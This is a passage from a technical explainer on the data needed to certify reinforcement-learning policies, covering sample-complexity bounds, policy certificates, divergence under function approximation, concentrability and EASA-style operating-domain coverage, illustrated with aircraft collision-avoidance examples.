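tries, where R is the largest reward for one step. (A second condition involving δ matters only when this number is small.) For a task the size of the police patrol, with 18 states, six steps, rewards scaled to at most 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 4,320³, or about 81 billion tries. At six shifts a night, collecting them for all 54 pairs would take two billion years. The threshold is sufficient but by no means necessary, and it shows mainly that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the task, whereas random exploration of the lock takes exponentially long.

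### The fewest episodes that can suffice

Later research has brought these numbers down a long way. The usual goal is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best. An episode is one complete run, such as one encounter with an intruder. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best possible rate for a finite task as

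S × A × H³ / ε² episodes

where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and assumes that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1.

The rate is called "minimax" because it describes the best algorithm on the hardest task of a given size. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no algorithm can improve on its order and that one achieves it for every ε. Earlier algorithms matched it only after a long initial period. For a task with 21 states (S), three actions (A) and eight steps (H), one earlier algorithm's initial period would be on the order of S³ × A × H³, or 14 million episodes. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) removed that restriction.

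The collision-avoidance example has those dimensions if time is counted as the step number and not as part of the state. The rate is then 21 × 3 × 8³/ε², or about 32,000/ε². If the developer rescales the rewards so that a near-collision lowers the total reward by about 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes on the order of 3 million encounters, and reducing it to 0.00001, which matches the safety target, takes about 3 × 10¹⁴.

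Dividing the total by the number of pairs gives an average of H³/ε² visits to each pair at each step, which is 51,200 for an error of 0.1. Apart from logarithmic factors, this average does not grow with the number of states, unlike the thresholds of E³ and R-max. An efficient algorithm distributes its visits unevenly, making most of them where they could change the policy. A low count elsewhere is therefore not necessarily a defect, and a uniform threshold requires more visits than are needed to find a near-optimal policy.

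### Certificates for individual episodes

A PAC guarantee limits how much experience the algorithm needs, but it gives little information about the policy in use at any moment. According to the Stanford AI Lab, older guarantees can limit how often an algorithm performs badly without identifying the episodes in which it does. *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore has the algorithm output a certificate before every episode, which is an interval containing the expected total rewards of both the current policy and the best policy. A certificate of 6.9 to 7.4 would mean that the current policy's expected total reward is at least 6.9 and at most 0.5 below that of the best policy.

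Their algorithm, ORLC, computes the upper end by planning with an optimistic estimate of every pair's value and the lower end by evaluating the same policy pessimistically. The gap between the two estimates shrinks as the visit counts grow. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certificates are correct at once, so a developer can look after every episode and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Hoeffding's inequality in its basic form does not allow this, since it assumes that the number of visits was fixed in advance. When transition probabilities do not vary with the step number, the number of episodes with a certificate wider than ε is of the order of

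S × A × H² / ε² + S² × A × H³ / ε

again without logarithmic factors. For small ε the first term dominates, and no algorithm can improve on its order.

Certificates let the developer compute the remaining error without knowing the true values, a problem the convergence theorem left open. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the required tolerance. In practice the intervals can be very wide. For the collision-avoidance example, with 168 states, eight steps and δ = 0.05, one term in ORLC's safety margin is about 9,600 after 530 visits to each pair. The total reward cannot exceed 8, so the certificate would rule out nothing. Bringing that term below 0.1 would take about 55 million visits to each pair. Dann and colleagues also provide a version whose intervals are tighter in practice.

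They tested a related algorithm on a simulated task with 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, with rewards that depended on background information that varied between episodes. After 2 million episodes, they changed the mix of situations. The policy's performance dropped suddenly, and the certificates widened at the same time. Over the whole run, the correlation between the certificates and the true shortfall was 0.94, which suggests that certificates can be useful warnings even when they are too wide to be guarantees.

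A certificate covers the expected total reward, not the outcome of a particular episode. Dann and colleagues suggest that high-stakes uses may need certificates for the low end of the reward distribution, which they leave to future work.

### What a visit threshold can certify

In a task with a few hundred pairs and a fast simulator, a visit threshold can support a precise claim. For instance, after 496 visits to each of the 504 pairs, the developer can state with 95% confidence that every estimated near-collision rate is within 0.1 of the true rate in the simulator. This margin is small enough to reject a policy that descends towards an intruder 200 feet below, but far too large to show that fewer than one encounter in 100,000 ends in a near-collision.

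The claim also depends on several assumptions:

- The agent always recognises which state it is in, and nothing that affects the outcome, such as turbulence, is missing from the state.
- The transition probabilities are the same in operation as in training.
- Repeated visits to a pair give independent outcomes, and the developer either fixed their number in advance or used a bound that allows for repeated checking.
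- The agent can reach every pair that matters. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept that an agent can learn to behave well only in states that it can sample often enough.

Even with accurate estimates for every state-action pair, we cannot classify each pair as safe or unsafe, because safety is a property of the whole policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a counterexample in which a safe policy and an unsafe policy use the same pair. In collision avoidance, for example, holding with ten seconds to go is fine if the agent climbs at the next decision, but carries a 2% risk if it holds again.

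The developer therefore has to combine the estimates into a risk for the whole encounter, and the errors add up. If the estimated probability of every possible event at the next step is within 0.01 of the truth, the near-collision risk over eight decisions may be off by as much as 0.08. A frozen policy takes only one action in each state, so its safety depends on at most 168 of the 504 pairs. Visits to the other 336 matter only for the claim that no better policy exists.

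## Large and continuous state spaces: what replaces visit counts

The collision-avoidance example has only 168 states because it records height in steps of 100 feet and time in steps of five seconds. A real sensor reports heights such as 213.7 feet. If height varies continuously and at random, the chance that two encounters pass through exactly the same state is zero. After a million encounters, the visit count would be one for each state the agent met and zero for all others, whether the training was good or bad. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that an agent could in principle try every state-action pair infinitely often in a finite space, but not in a continuous one. The main condition of the convergence theorem therefore fails in continuous spaces even with unlimited training.

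Developers of agents with large or continuous state spaces usually monitor performance instead of visit counts. In cart-pole, a standard exercise, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The state consists of four continuous numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that no agent can visit every state-action pair in this problem and that nobody can know when training is complete. Training customarily stops when the agent averages at least 475 out of 500 over 100 consecutive episodes. An agent can reach that average without encountering most of the states from which it might later have to recover.

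### Dividing the space into cells

One way to get a finite number of states is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as a single state. The covering number is the number of cells of a given size needed to cover the space. With k divisions along each of d dimensions, it is k^d, which grows exponentially with d. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

For cart-pole, ten divisions per dimension give 10⁴ cells and, with two actions, 20,000 cell-action pairs. A computer can easily store a table of that size, but filling it accurately enough to come within 5 points of the best score takes on the order of 10¹¹ episodes of 500 steps, even at the best possible rate for tables, S × A × H³/ε².

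Driving requires far more cells. Kusari also uses a motorway simulator that describes each vehicle by two coordinates and two components of velocity. Five vehicles make 20 dimensions, and dividing each dimension into ten gives 10²⁰ cells. At a million tests per second, testing each cell once would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years. A simulator ten times as fast would offset only one extra dimension. The cells would also be coarse. On a 200-metre stretch of road, each would be 20 metres long, so a single cell could contain both a safe gap and a collision.

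Many of these cells don't matter, because two cars cannot occupy the same place and real traffic never produces most combinations of speeds. Kusari therefore projects the visited states onto a plane, lays a grid over them and reports the share of grid cells that contain at least one state. In 50 cart-pole runs, choosing starting states that filled the gaps raised this score by 19.5% and the reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. The score can help a team compare training runs, but it is weak evidence of safety. The visited states set the edges of the grid, so regions that the agent never approached fall outside it and don't lower the score. Kusari calls the measure "pseudo-coverage" because a higher score is better but no score shows that coverage is complete.

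Software can also form the cells from data. *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) groups recorded states into clusters and links them into a finite graph of the policy's behaviour. A model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching given states, then looks for unsafe paths. If it finds none, the policy may still be unsafe, because the recordings may lack the transitions that lead to an accident. The method therefore searches further, starting from states that look risky and moving towards those that the data cover poorly. The statistical guarantee for this search assumes that the graph includes everything the agent can reach, which a finite set of recordings cannot establish.

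### When one test is enough for a cell

Testing one point per cell makes sense only if the other points in the cell behave similarly. Suppose each test yields a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between the two aircraft minus the minimum allowed. A positive margin means that the encounter was safe. Suppose also that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between two starting states. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) If the test at the centre of a cell gives a margin m, the margin at a distance r from the centre is at least m − L × r. In a cube of width w in d dimensions, the corners are farthest from the centre, at a distance of w√d/2. One test therefore covers the whole cell if

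m > L × w × √d / 2

If every dimension is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and every test gives a margin of 0.1, a cell in four dimensions can be almost 0.1/L wide, because √d/2 is 1. Covering the space then takes about (10L)⁴ cells.

| Dimensions | L | Cells | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 50 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 17 hours |
| 4 | 256 | 4 × 10¹³ | 16 months |
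| 20 | 1 | 10²⁷ | 30 trillion years |

An L of 256 is plausible. If a small difference between two encounters can double at each decision, it can grow 256-fold in eight decisions.

Cells can be wide where the margin is large. Where the margin is only 0.05, the cell width has to be halved, so in four dimensions 16 small cells replace each large one. Close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states, the margin approaches zero and no cell is small enough. The method therefore works best for a policy that stays far from unsafe states throughout its domain.

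For many learned agents, L does not exist because the policy switches between separate actions. Suppose the aircraft must pass at least 200 feet apart and a climb adds 250 feet of separation. The agent climbs if the intruder is up to 150 feet below and holds if it is any lower. The margin is 199 feet when the intruder is 149 feet below and the agent climbs, but −49 feet when the intruder is 151 feet below and the agent holds, a change of 124 feet per foot of height. Between 149.9 and 150.1 feet, the margin changes by about 1,250 feet per foot, and this ratio grows without limit as the two heights approach 150 feet from either side.

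Tests may not reveal such a jump. Tests at 0, 100 and 250 feet give margins of 50, 150 and 50 feet, which suggest an L of about 1. With that value, the test at 100 feet would appear to cover every height up to 250 feet, yet the policy fails between 150 and 200. The largest slope among the tested points is only a lower limit on L, so a developer needs to find the upper limit another way, such as by analyzing the aircraft's equations and the policy together.

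We can repair the argument by splitting cells along the switching boundary, or by showing that every action the policy takes anywhere in a cell is safe throughout that cell. Both repairs require a proof about all the points in the cell, not just a test at its centre. If turbulence makes outcomes vary, testers must estimate a failure probability, which takes many runs at each centre instead of one.

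### Why function approximation breaks the convergence theorem

Most agents for large state spaces use function approximators, such as neural networks. Sharing parameters between states lets an agent act sensibly in states it has never visited, but it also invalidates a step in the convergence proof. When values are stored in a table, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. A function approximator may not be able to represent the updated values exactly, so the learner uses the closest fit, and this fitting can increase the largest error by more than the discount reduces it.

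Leemon Baird published the best-known counterexample in 1995. One version has seven states, and every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is zero too. The policy whose value the agent wants to learn always moves to state 7. The formula has eight adjustable numbers, θ₀ to θ₇:

V(i) = θ₀ + 2θᵢ for states 1 to 6

V(7) = 2θ₀ + θ₇

*Baird Counterexample is Solved* (2023) points out that this formula can represent the true values exactly, for instance with all eight numbers at zero. Suppose θ₇ starts at 10 and the others at 1, so that V is 3 in states 1 to 6 and 12 in state 7. With γ = 0.95, the target in every state is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4. In each round of updates, six states raise θ₀ and only state 7 lowers it, by much less. Because V(7) contains θ₀ twice, V(7) rises, and so do all the targets in the next round. With a step size of 0.01, V(7) is about 13 after one round, 150 after 100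 rounds and −14,000 after 1,000. The estimates swing between positive and negative values, and the swings keep growing.

In this example every state receives the same number of visits, and that number grows without limit. Training coverage is perfect, and the estimates still diverge. Three ingredients together make this possible:

- Function approximation, because the states share adjustable numbers.
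- Bootstrapping, which means that the agent computes its targets from its own estimates.
- Off-policy learning, which means that the data come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about. Here the data contain all seven states equally often, while the policy itself would stay in state 7 after its first move.

Researchers call the combination the "deadly triad". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the ingredients are safe together, which helps explain the success of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, which used a neural network and bootstrapping but learned from its own games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a proof that learning from the policy's own data converges for linear formulas like Baird's, but the proof does not extend to neural networks in general.

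Jiang and Xie cite a proof that learning can diverge even with infinite data, perfect fitting and a formula that can represent the true values. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a two-state task small enough to check by hand. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, all rewards are zero and the discount is 0.99. If the formula gives state 1 the value θ and state 2 the value 2θ, both targets are 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ. When the data contain both states equally often, least-squares fitting makes the new θ 1.188 times the old one, so the error grows by 19% per round. When the data come only from state 2, where the policy spends nearly all its time, the new θ is 0.99 times the old one and the error shrinks toward zero.

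In practice, learning with all three ingredients often works. Deep Q-learning, the neural-network version of Q-learning, uses all of them, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but it still learned to play many Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) set out to explain this success. In the experiments in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks even converged steadily when trained on Baird's example, which targets linear formulas. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) offers a remedy for divergence that holds the targets fixed for many updates and caps the estimates.

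Exploding values are also easy to notice, so a developer would discard such a run. Errors that are harder to notice are more dangerous for certification. According to Steier, the most common failure with function approximation is a run that seems to converge but ends at an inferior policy because small fitting errors have accumulated from step to step.

### Concentrability

Current theory replaces the count for each pair with a comparison between what the policy does and what the data contain. Most of this theory concerns offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Let d(s,a) be the share of a policy's decisions that fall on the pair (s,a), with later decisions counting for less, and let μ(s,a) be that pair's share of the data. The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

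C = max d(s,a) / μ(s,a)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that collision avoidance had only four state-action pairs:

| Pair | Share of the policy's decisions | Share of the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away, hold | 90% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Intruder close below, climb | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| Intruder close above, descend | 4% | 0.2% | 20 |
| Intruder close, hold | 0% | 0.8% | 0 |

The coefficient C is 20, and the pair that determines it is descending when an intruder is close. If the recorded pilots had never descended in that situation, C would be infinite, and the data alone could not show what a descent leads to. The excess quiet flight in the data doesn't raise C, but it doesn't make up for the shortage of descents either.

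Jiang and Xie show how C affects the amount of data required. For one standard method, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most of the order of

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C × ln(F/δ) / n)

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, F is the number of value functions that the formula can express and n is the number of recorded transitions. (For a formula with infinitely many settings, another measure of its flexibility replaces ln F.) The number of states does not appear, so the bound also works in a continuous space. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, a million candidate functions and 95% confidence, an error of 0.1 takes about 670,000 transitions if C is 1 and 13 million if C is 20, leaving out constants. An error of 0.00001 with C = 20 takes about 10¹⁵.

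A low coefficient, like a high visit count, does not guarantee that the data include rare dangers. If the policy and the data-collection process each meet a state once in a million decisions, its ratio is a perfect 1, but a finite set of recordings may not contain that state at all.

The coefficient C also depends on which policies the data have to cover. An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate needs good data on every policy it might pick, including bad ones whose estimates happen to be high. Such data can be impossible to get. If each sequence of actions leads to a different state, as in a branching tree, then with three actions and eight decisions C is at least 3⁸ = 6,561 for some policy, whatever the data. With 20 decisions, this lower bound is about 3.5 billion. Real recordings are also one-sided. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*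 (2024) notes that we shouldn't expect much data on cars driving off cliffs.

Even when the data cover every policy well, a learner may need a very large number of samples. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, constructed tasks in which C is at most 16 for all policies and the learner has only two candidate value functions, which between them include the true values of every policy. Any algorithm still needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. That is about 5 million samples for 10²⁰ states and 10 billion for 10³⁰, and there is no upper limit in a continuous space. These are worst cases, and a real task may be much easier.

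These tasks are hard because there is too much coverage. The data include states that no policy can reach, and the learner cannot separate their influence from that of the reachable ones. Adding physically impossible encounters to the data may therefore weaken a team's guarantee. Foster and colleagues prove a similar limit for data that come only from policies someone could actually run, but this limit leaves open whether a number of samples exponential in C or in 1/(1 − γ) would be enough. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that learning can be sample-efficient when the data consist of whole episodes, C is bounded, and the value of every policy is a linear function of known features.

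Most positive results assume Bellman completeness, which means that if the formula can express a value function, it can also express the targets computed from that function. The two-state task violates this condition because its targets are equal in both states, but the formula always makes the second value twice the first. A larger network is the normal remedy for a poor fit, but Jiang and Xie point out that it can make completeness harder to satisfy, since every function the network gains brings new targets that it also has to express.

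### Structural dimensions

Another line of theory tries to measure a task's underlying complexity with a single small number. Steier gives the example of a robot arm whose camera images have millions of pixels but whose task depends on perhaps twenty quantities, such as joint angles and the position of an object.

The simplest case is a linear Markov decision process. Here the developer knows d features of each state-action pair, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of them. A standard algorithm then needs on the order of

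d³ × H⁴ / ε² episodes

where H is again the number of steps per episode. The number of states has disappeared. The power of H is higher than in a table because an error in one feature affects every state that shares it, and these errors compound from step to step.

Steier suggests five features for cart-pole: the four state variables and an indicator of the chosen action. With 500 steps and an error of 5 points, the linear rate gives about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes, which is no better than the 10¹¹ for a table with ten divisions per dimension. But with 100 divisions per dimension, the table would need 10¹⁵ episodes, while the linear figure would stay the same. Neither figure describes what good algorithms need in practice, and the linear one holds only if cart-pole is linear in those features. Steier expects that assumption to fail when the pole leans far over, which is when the agent is close to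 failing.

Other measures do not require known features. They use the Bellman error, the average gap between a candidate's estimates and the targets computed from them. The Bellman rank is the smallest number B for which B numbers per policy and B numbers per candidate are enough to calculate this error for every combination of the two. The number of rounds a learner needs to rule out wrong candidates then grows with B, not with the number of states. The Bellman–Eluder dimension is more general. It is the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the error at each pair cannot be predicted from the errors at the earlier ones. In a table, no pair's error can be predicted from the others, so the dimension equals the number of pairs. It can be far smaller if the states are closely related.

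### Pessimism about poorly covered actions

When the data cover some actions poorly, a learner can act on a cautious estimate of each action's value. Suppose the recordings of the 200-foot state contain 10,000 climbs with an average reward of −2 and five descents with an average of −1. The true value of descending is −301, but five descents have a 17% chance of all ending safely. A learner that compares averages would descend. A pessimistic learner first subtracts a margin for uncertainty. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 14 points for the climbs and 607 for the descents. The cautious estimates are −16 and −608, so the agent climbs.

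Pessimism counters overestimated extrapolation, in which an algorithm assigns unrealistically high values to state-action pairs that the data hardly contain (*A Tutorial*, 2025). With pessimism, the data also no longer have to cover every policy, because the learned policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. If none of those policies is safe, this guarantee does not make the learned policy safe.

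In a linear task, the pessimistic margin shows what becomes of a visit count. For a pair with the feature list φ, it is

β × √(φᵀ (Σφᵢφᵢᵀ + I)⁻¹ φ)

where the sum runs over all recorded transitions, I is the identity matrix and β depends on the confidence level. If every pair has a feature of its own, as in a table, the expression becomes β/√(N(s,a) + 1), so the margin shrinks as the visits accumulate. With shared features, a visit also counts towards similar pairs, to the extent that their features point in the same direction. A pair that the agent has never tried can therefore have a small margin, provided the features are right.

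Many practical methods use a form of caution that takes less computation, penalising the agent for departing from the recorded policy. Jiang and Xie consider this too weak. The penalty limits how much more likely the agent may be than the recorded policy to take an action at each decision, but these ratios multiply over an encounter. If the limit is a factor of 2, a sequence of eight actions can be up to 256 times as likely under the agent as under the recorded policy.

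### A deployment gate that 5,000 episodes did not pass

Steier turns these ideas into a test for deciding whether the data support a learned policy. It gives each recorded transition a weight w, an estimate of how much more often the new policy would meet that pair than the data do. The gate then checks three numbers:

- The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², must be at least 200. If 10 of 1,000 transitions have a weight of 100 and the rest have zero, for example, the effective size is only 10.
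- The 99th percentile of the weights must be at most 30.
- The 95th percentile of the leverage scores must be at most 0.5. A leverage score is the quantity under the square root in the pessimistic margin (up to a constant), so a high score marks a pair with few similar pairs in the data.

In Steier's example, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 30 steps per episode. Running a random policy for 5,000 episodes gives 150,000 steps, an average of 1,500 per square. A pessimistic algorithm learns a new policy from these data. The gate rejects the new policy, with an effective sample size of 74, a weight percentile of 115 and a leverage percentile of 0.81. The new policy concentrates on a few good routes that the random policy, which spread its visits over the whole grid, seldom completed.

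The team then runs the learned policy itself for 200 episodes, with occasional random actions. The three numbers change to 312, 21 and 0.42, and the policy passes. A policy certificate bounds the policy's shortfall at 0.12 of the maximum reward per episode, within the chosen tolerance of 0.15.

Steier published no code or data for this example and describes the thresholds as practical defaults, so the numbers illustrate the procedure but are not experimental evidence. In the example, 200 relevant episodes can be more useful than 5,000 random ones, which agrees with the theory of concentrability. For a safety case, the gate has several weaknesses. The weights come from simulated runs in a learned model, which is least reliable where data are scarce. The gate uses percentiles that exclude the worst 1% of weights and the worst 5% of leverage scores. Collecting the extra episodes required running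 an unapproved policy with random actions, which is harmless on a grid but not in an aircraft. A tolerance of 15% of the reward is also far too loose to establish a failure rate of one in 100,000 encounters.

### What a developer can check for a deep network

To apply any of these guarantees to a neural network, a developer has to show that the guarantee's assumptions hold. Bellman completeness is among the hardest to check. Steier recommends fitting values on one part of the data and checking on the rest that the average squared gap between estimates and their targets is small. Jiang and Xie explain why this can mislead when outcomes are random. In the 200-foot state, climbing has a true value of −2, but a single climb brings either −1 or, once in 1,000 times, −1,001. The correct estimate therefore has an average squared gap of 999, while an estimate that is wrong by 10 points has a gap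 of 1,099. The test mostly measures the randomness of the task, so a strict threshold would reject even correct values.

Baird proposed a way around this for cases where a simulator is available. The developer runs the same action twice from the same state and multiplies the two gaps. The random parts average out to zero, leaving the squared error. This does not work with recordings of real operation, because the same continuous state almost never occurs twice.

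The concentrability coefficient is also generally unknown because it depends on where the policy would lead in the real environment. Pessimism needs a reliable uncertainty margin for every state-action pair, which is available for linear formulas. For deep networks, developers often use the last layer as the feature list, and Jiang and Xie note that this breaks the guarantee. Some theory covers neural networks directly, but it requires networks much wider than the number of training examples, trained in very small steps. Developers can easily check both conditions. Steier reports that most practical systems violate them and concludes that guarantees of this kind are "largely absent" for ordinary deep networks.

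If the policy is frozen and a good simulator exists, the developer can run the policy, record the states it visits and compare them with the training data. States far from all the training data are good candidates for further tests. The comparison can still miss rare situations that appear in neither the simulated runs nor the training data.

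## Covering the operating domain: cells, combinations and representative data

To find conditions missing from its data, a developer needs a list that does not come from the agent's experience. Certification uses the declared operational design domain (ODD) as that list, and the developer has to show that the evidence covers all of it, including any conditions the agent has not encountered.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, group an ODD's parameters into environment (such as wind), operation (such as altitude and speed) and system health (such as a failed sensor). Their example is a learned component for take-off, declared for speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level,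 so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above. This improves the model's coverage, but another part of the system must then handle take-offs from airfields below sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a data set could cover the whole declared range and contain none of those take-offs.

### What EASA asks for

EASA sets out its expectations for learned components in a 2024 concept paper. Although this issue does not yet extend to reinforcement learning, four of its items define what coverage of an ODD would mean:

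- **DM-07-1** concerns completeness. The developer reviews whether the data sets cover the ODD, for example by dividing it into many-dimensional cells and counting the data points in each.
- **DM-07-2** concerns representativeness. The data should be independent samples from the input space, "according to the right distribution". For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, including the chi-squared test.
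- **DM-08** asks the developer to verify that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- **LM-16** asks for an evaluation of the trained model's performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". Checks that small disturbances of the input do not upset the model should cover the whole ODD.

EASA gives no figures for cell size, points per cell or the "necessary level", and does not regard the paper as definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

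Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose the ODD has 1,000 cells, and one of them, a close encounter in icing, accounts for one encounter in 100,000. A representative set of 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of leaving that cell empty. A set with ten encounters in every cell covers it, but contains the rare case 100 times as often as real traffic does. If the agent always fails in that cell and nowhere else, the second set gives a failure rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.001%. The developer can correct the figure by weighting each cell by its real frequency, but only if that frequency is known.

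EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of the two-year MLEAP research project, describes this trade-off as unavoidable, because developers have to amplify rare cases for a model to learn them. The project team, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, found almost no tools made for measuring either property. It also pointed out that an objective estimate requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the system will meet. The team tried general-purpose methods on data for a drone collision-avoidance system, on images of aircraft damage and on speech, where the results were not helpful. In the project's executive summary, *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues call the information from all these methods "fuzzy". Experts have to interpret it, and no single method was enough for any of the problems.

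### Pairs, triples and full combinations

Asking for pairs of parameters, as LM-16 does, is much cheaper than asking for every combination. Suppose an ODD has four parameters with three values each. There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations of all four. There are six ways to choose two of the parameters and nine pairs of values for each choice, so there are 54 pairs. Every test contains six of them, and nine well-chosen tests contain all 54:

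| Test | Weather | Altitude | Intruder | Intruder's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Low | Airliner | Level |
| 2 | Calm | Medium | Light aircraft | Descending |
| 3 | Calm | High | Drone | Climbing |
| 4 | Gusts | Low | Light aircraft | Climbing |
| 5 | Gusts | Medium | Drone | Level |
| 6 | Gusts | High | Airliner | Descending |
| 7 | Icing | Low | Drone | Descending |
| 8 | Icing | Medium | Airliner | Climbing |
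| 9 | Icing | High | Light aircraft | Level |

Pairwise coverage is 100%, but the tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. If the agent fails only when it meets an airliner at low altitude in icing, none of the nine tests will reveal the failure. Covering all triples takes 27 tests, and covering all combinations takes 81. The reduction in tests from covering only pairs grows quickly with the size of the domain. Ten parameters with ten values each have ten billion combinations, but 121 tests can cover all the pairs.

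Pairwise coverage works well when failures depend on one or two conditions, but in collision avoidance the danger usually depends on at least three. An agent's aircraft climbing at 1,000 feet per minute will collide with an intruder 500 feet above it if they meet in 30 seconds, but no two of those values are dangerous by themselves. At the same climb rate and starting altitude difference, the aircraft will pass 333 feet apart if they meet in 10 seconds, and the agent's aircraft will be 500 feet above the intruder if they meet in 60 seconds.

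### From 55 million cells to 76,416

At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set a stricter standard than pairs. They count a domain as covered only when at least one data point lies in every cell, across all the parameters at once. They applied this to VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs:

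- The intruder's height relative to the aircraft, within 1,500 feet above or below, in 100 intervals of 30 feet.
- The aircraft's own vertical rate, up to 3,200 feet per minute in either direction, in 32 intervals.
- The intruder's vertical rate, also in 32 intervals.
- The time to the closest approach, up to 60 seconds, in 60 intervals.
- The previous advisory, which has nine possible values.

Multiplying these gives 55,296,000 cells. The team then merged the nine previous advisories into one, because they prevent the advice from flickering and do not describe the encounter's geometry. It also fixed the intruder's vertical rate, because the intruders in its simulations always flew level. These two changes left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

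The next stage used the physics of the encounter. A near mid-air collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers 53.3 feet per second, so with τ seconds to go, it can only come that close to a level intruder if the height difference is at most

100 + 53.3 × τ feet

With ten seconds left, for example, the limit is 633 feet, so the team dropped cells beyond it. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and excludes no cells. The team also dropped all cells in which the aircraft are moving apart, such as those where the intruder is above and the agent's aircraft is descending. The two rules left 76,416 cells.

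The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations. They occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), with about 300 rows per occupied cell, but only 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%). Coverage fell because the rules had removed more than two thirds of the occupied cells. Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure, since nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The practical result is a list of 74,415 empty cells, which a developer can turn into new test encounters.

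An earlier trial used a much coarser check. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes work with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, for maintenance on the ground. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project checked completeness by combining mission types with operating environments and judging the resulting distribution by eye.

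### Whether the cuts keep every dangerous case

Stefani and colleagues state that their reductions discard no safety-relevant combination. The individual cuts don't all support that claim.

Merging the previous advisories is risky because they are an input to the system. In the same geometry, the network may give one advisory if its previous one was to climb and a different one if it had issued none. Once these cases are merged, a test of either counts for both. The previous advisory is arguably not an operating condition, so it may not belong in the ODD, but then the developer has to cover it elsewhere.

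Fixing the intruder's vertical rate is legitimate only if the declared domain excludes intruders that climb or descend. It also affects the height limit. An intruder 1,000 feet above the agent's aircraft with ten seconds to go is well beyond the 633-foot limit. But if it descends at 3,200 feet per minute while the agent's aircraft climbs at the same rate, they reach the same height in 9.4 seconds. The paper acknowledges that manoeuvring intruders require a higher limit, calculated from the sum of both rates.

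For level intruders, the height limit is sound, but the way it is applied drops slightly too many cells. The published total of 76,416 can be reproduced exactly by keeping only the cells whose centres are within the limit. On that basis, 1,088 of the dropped cells lie partly within the limit. A developer can avoid this by keeping every cell that is at least partly within the limit.

The rule about diverging aircraft is the weakest, and it removes half of the 192,000 cells. Aircraft can be moving apart and still pass too close. If the intruder is 50 feet above the agent's aircraft 20 seconds before they pass, and the agent's aircraft is descending at 100 feet per minute, they pass 83 feet apart, which counts as a near mid-air collision under the study's definition. The centres of 474 of the removed cells also lead to near mid-air collisions.

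More importantly, the rule assumes that the aircraft will keep moving as they are, but the test is meant to find out what the agent will do next. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above, the agent's aircraft is descending and the two will meet in 25 seconds. If the agent wrongly orders a climb, a rate of only 720 feet per minute is enough to bring its aircraft to the intruder's height by then. Turning a safe encounter into a collision is one of the worst faults a collision-avoidance system can have, and a test set built from the 76,416 cells would never start an encounter in the states where this could happen.

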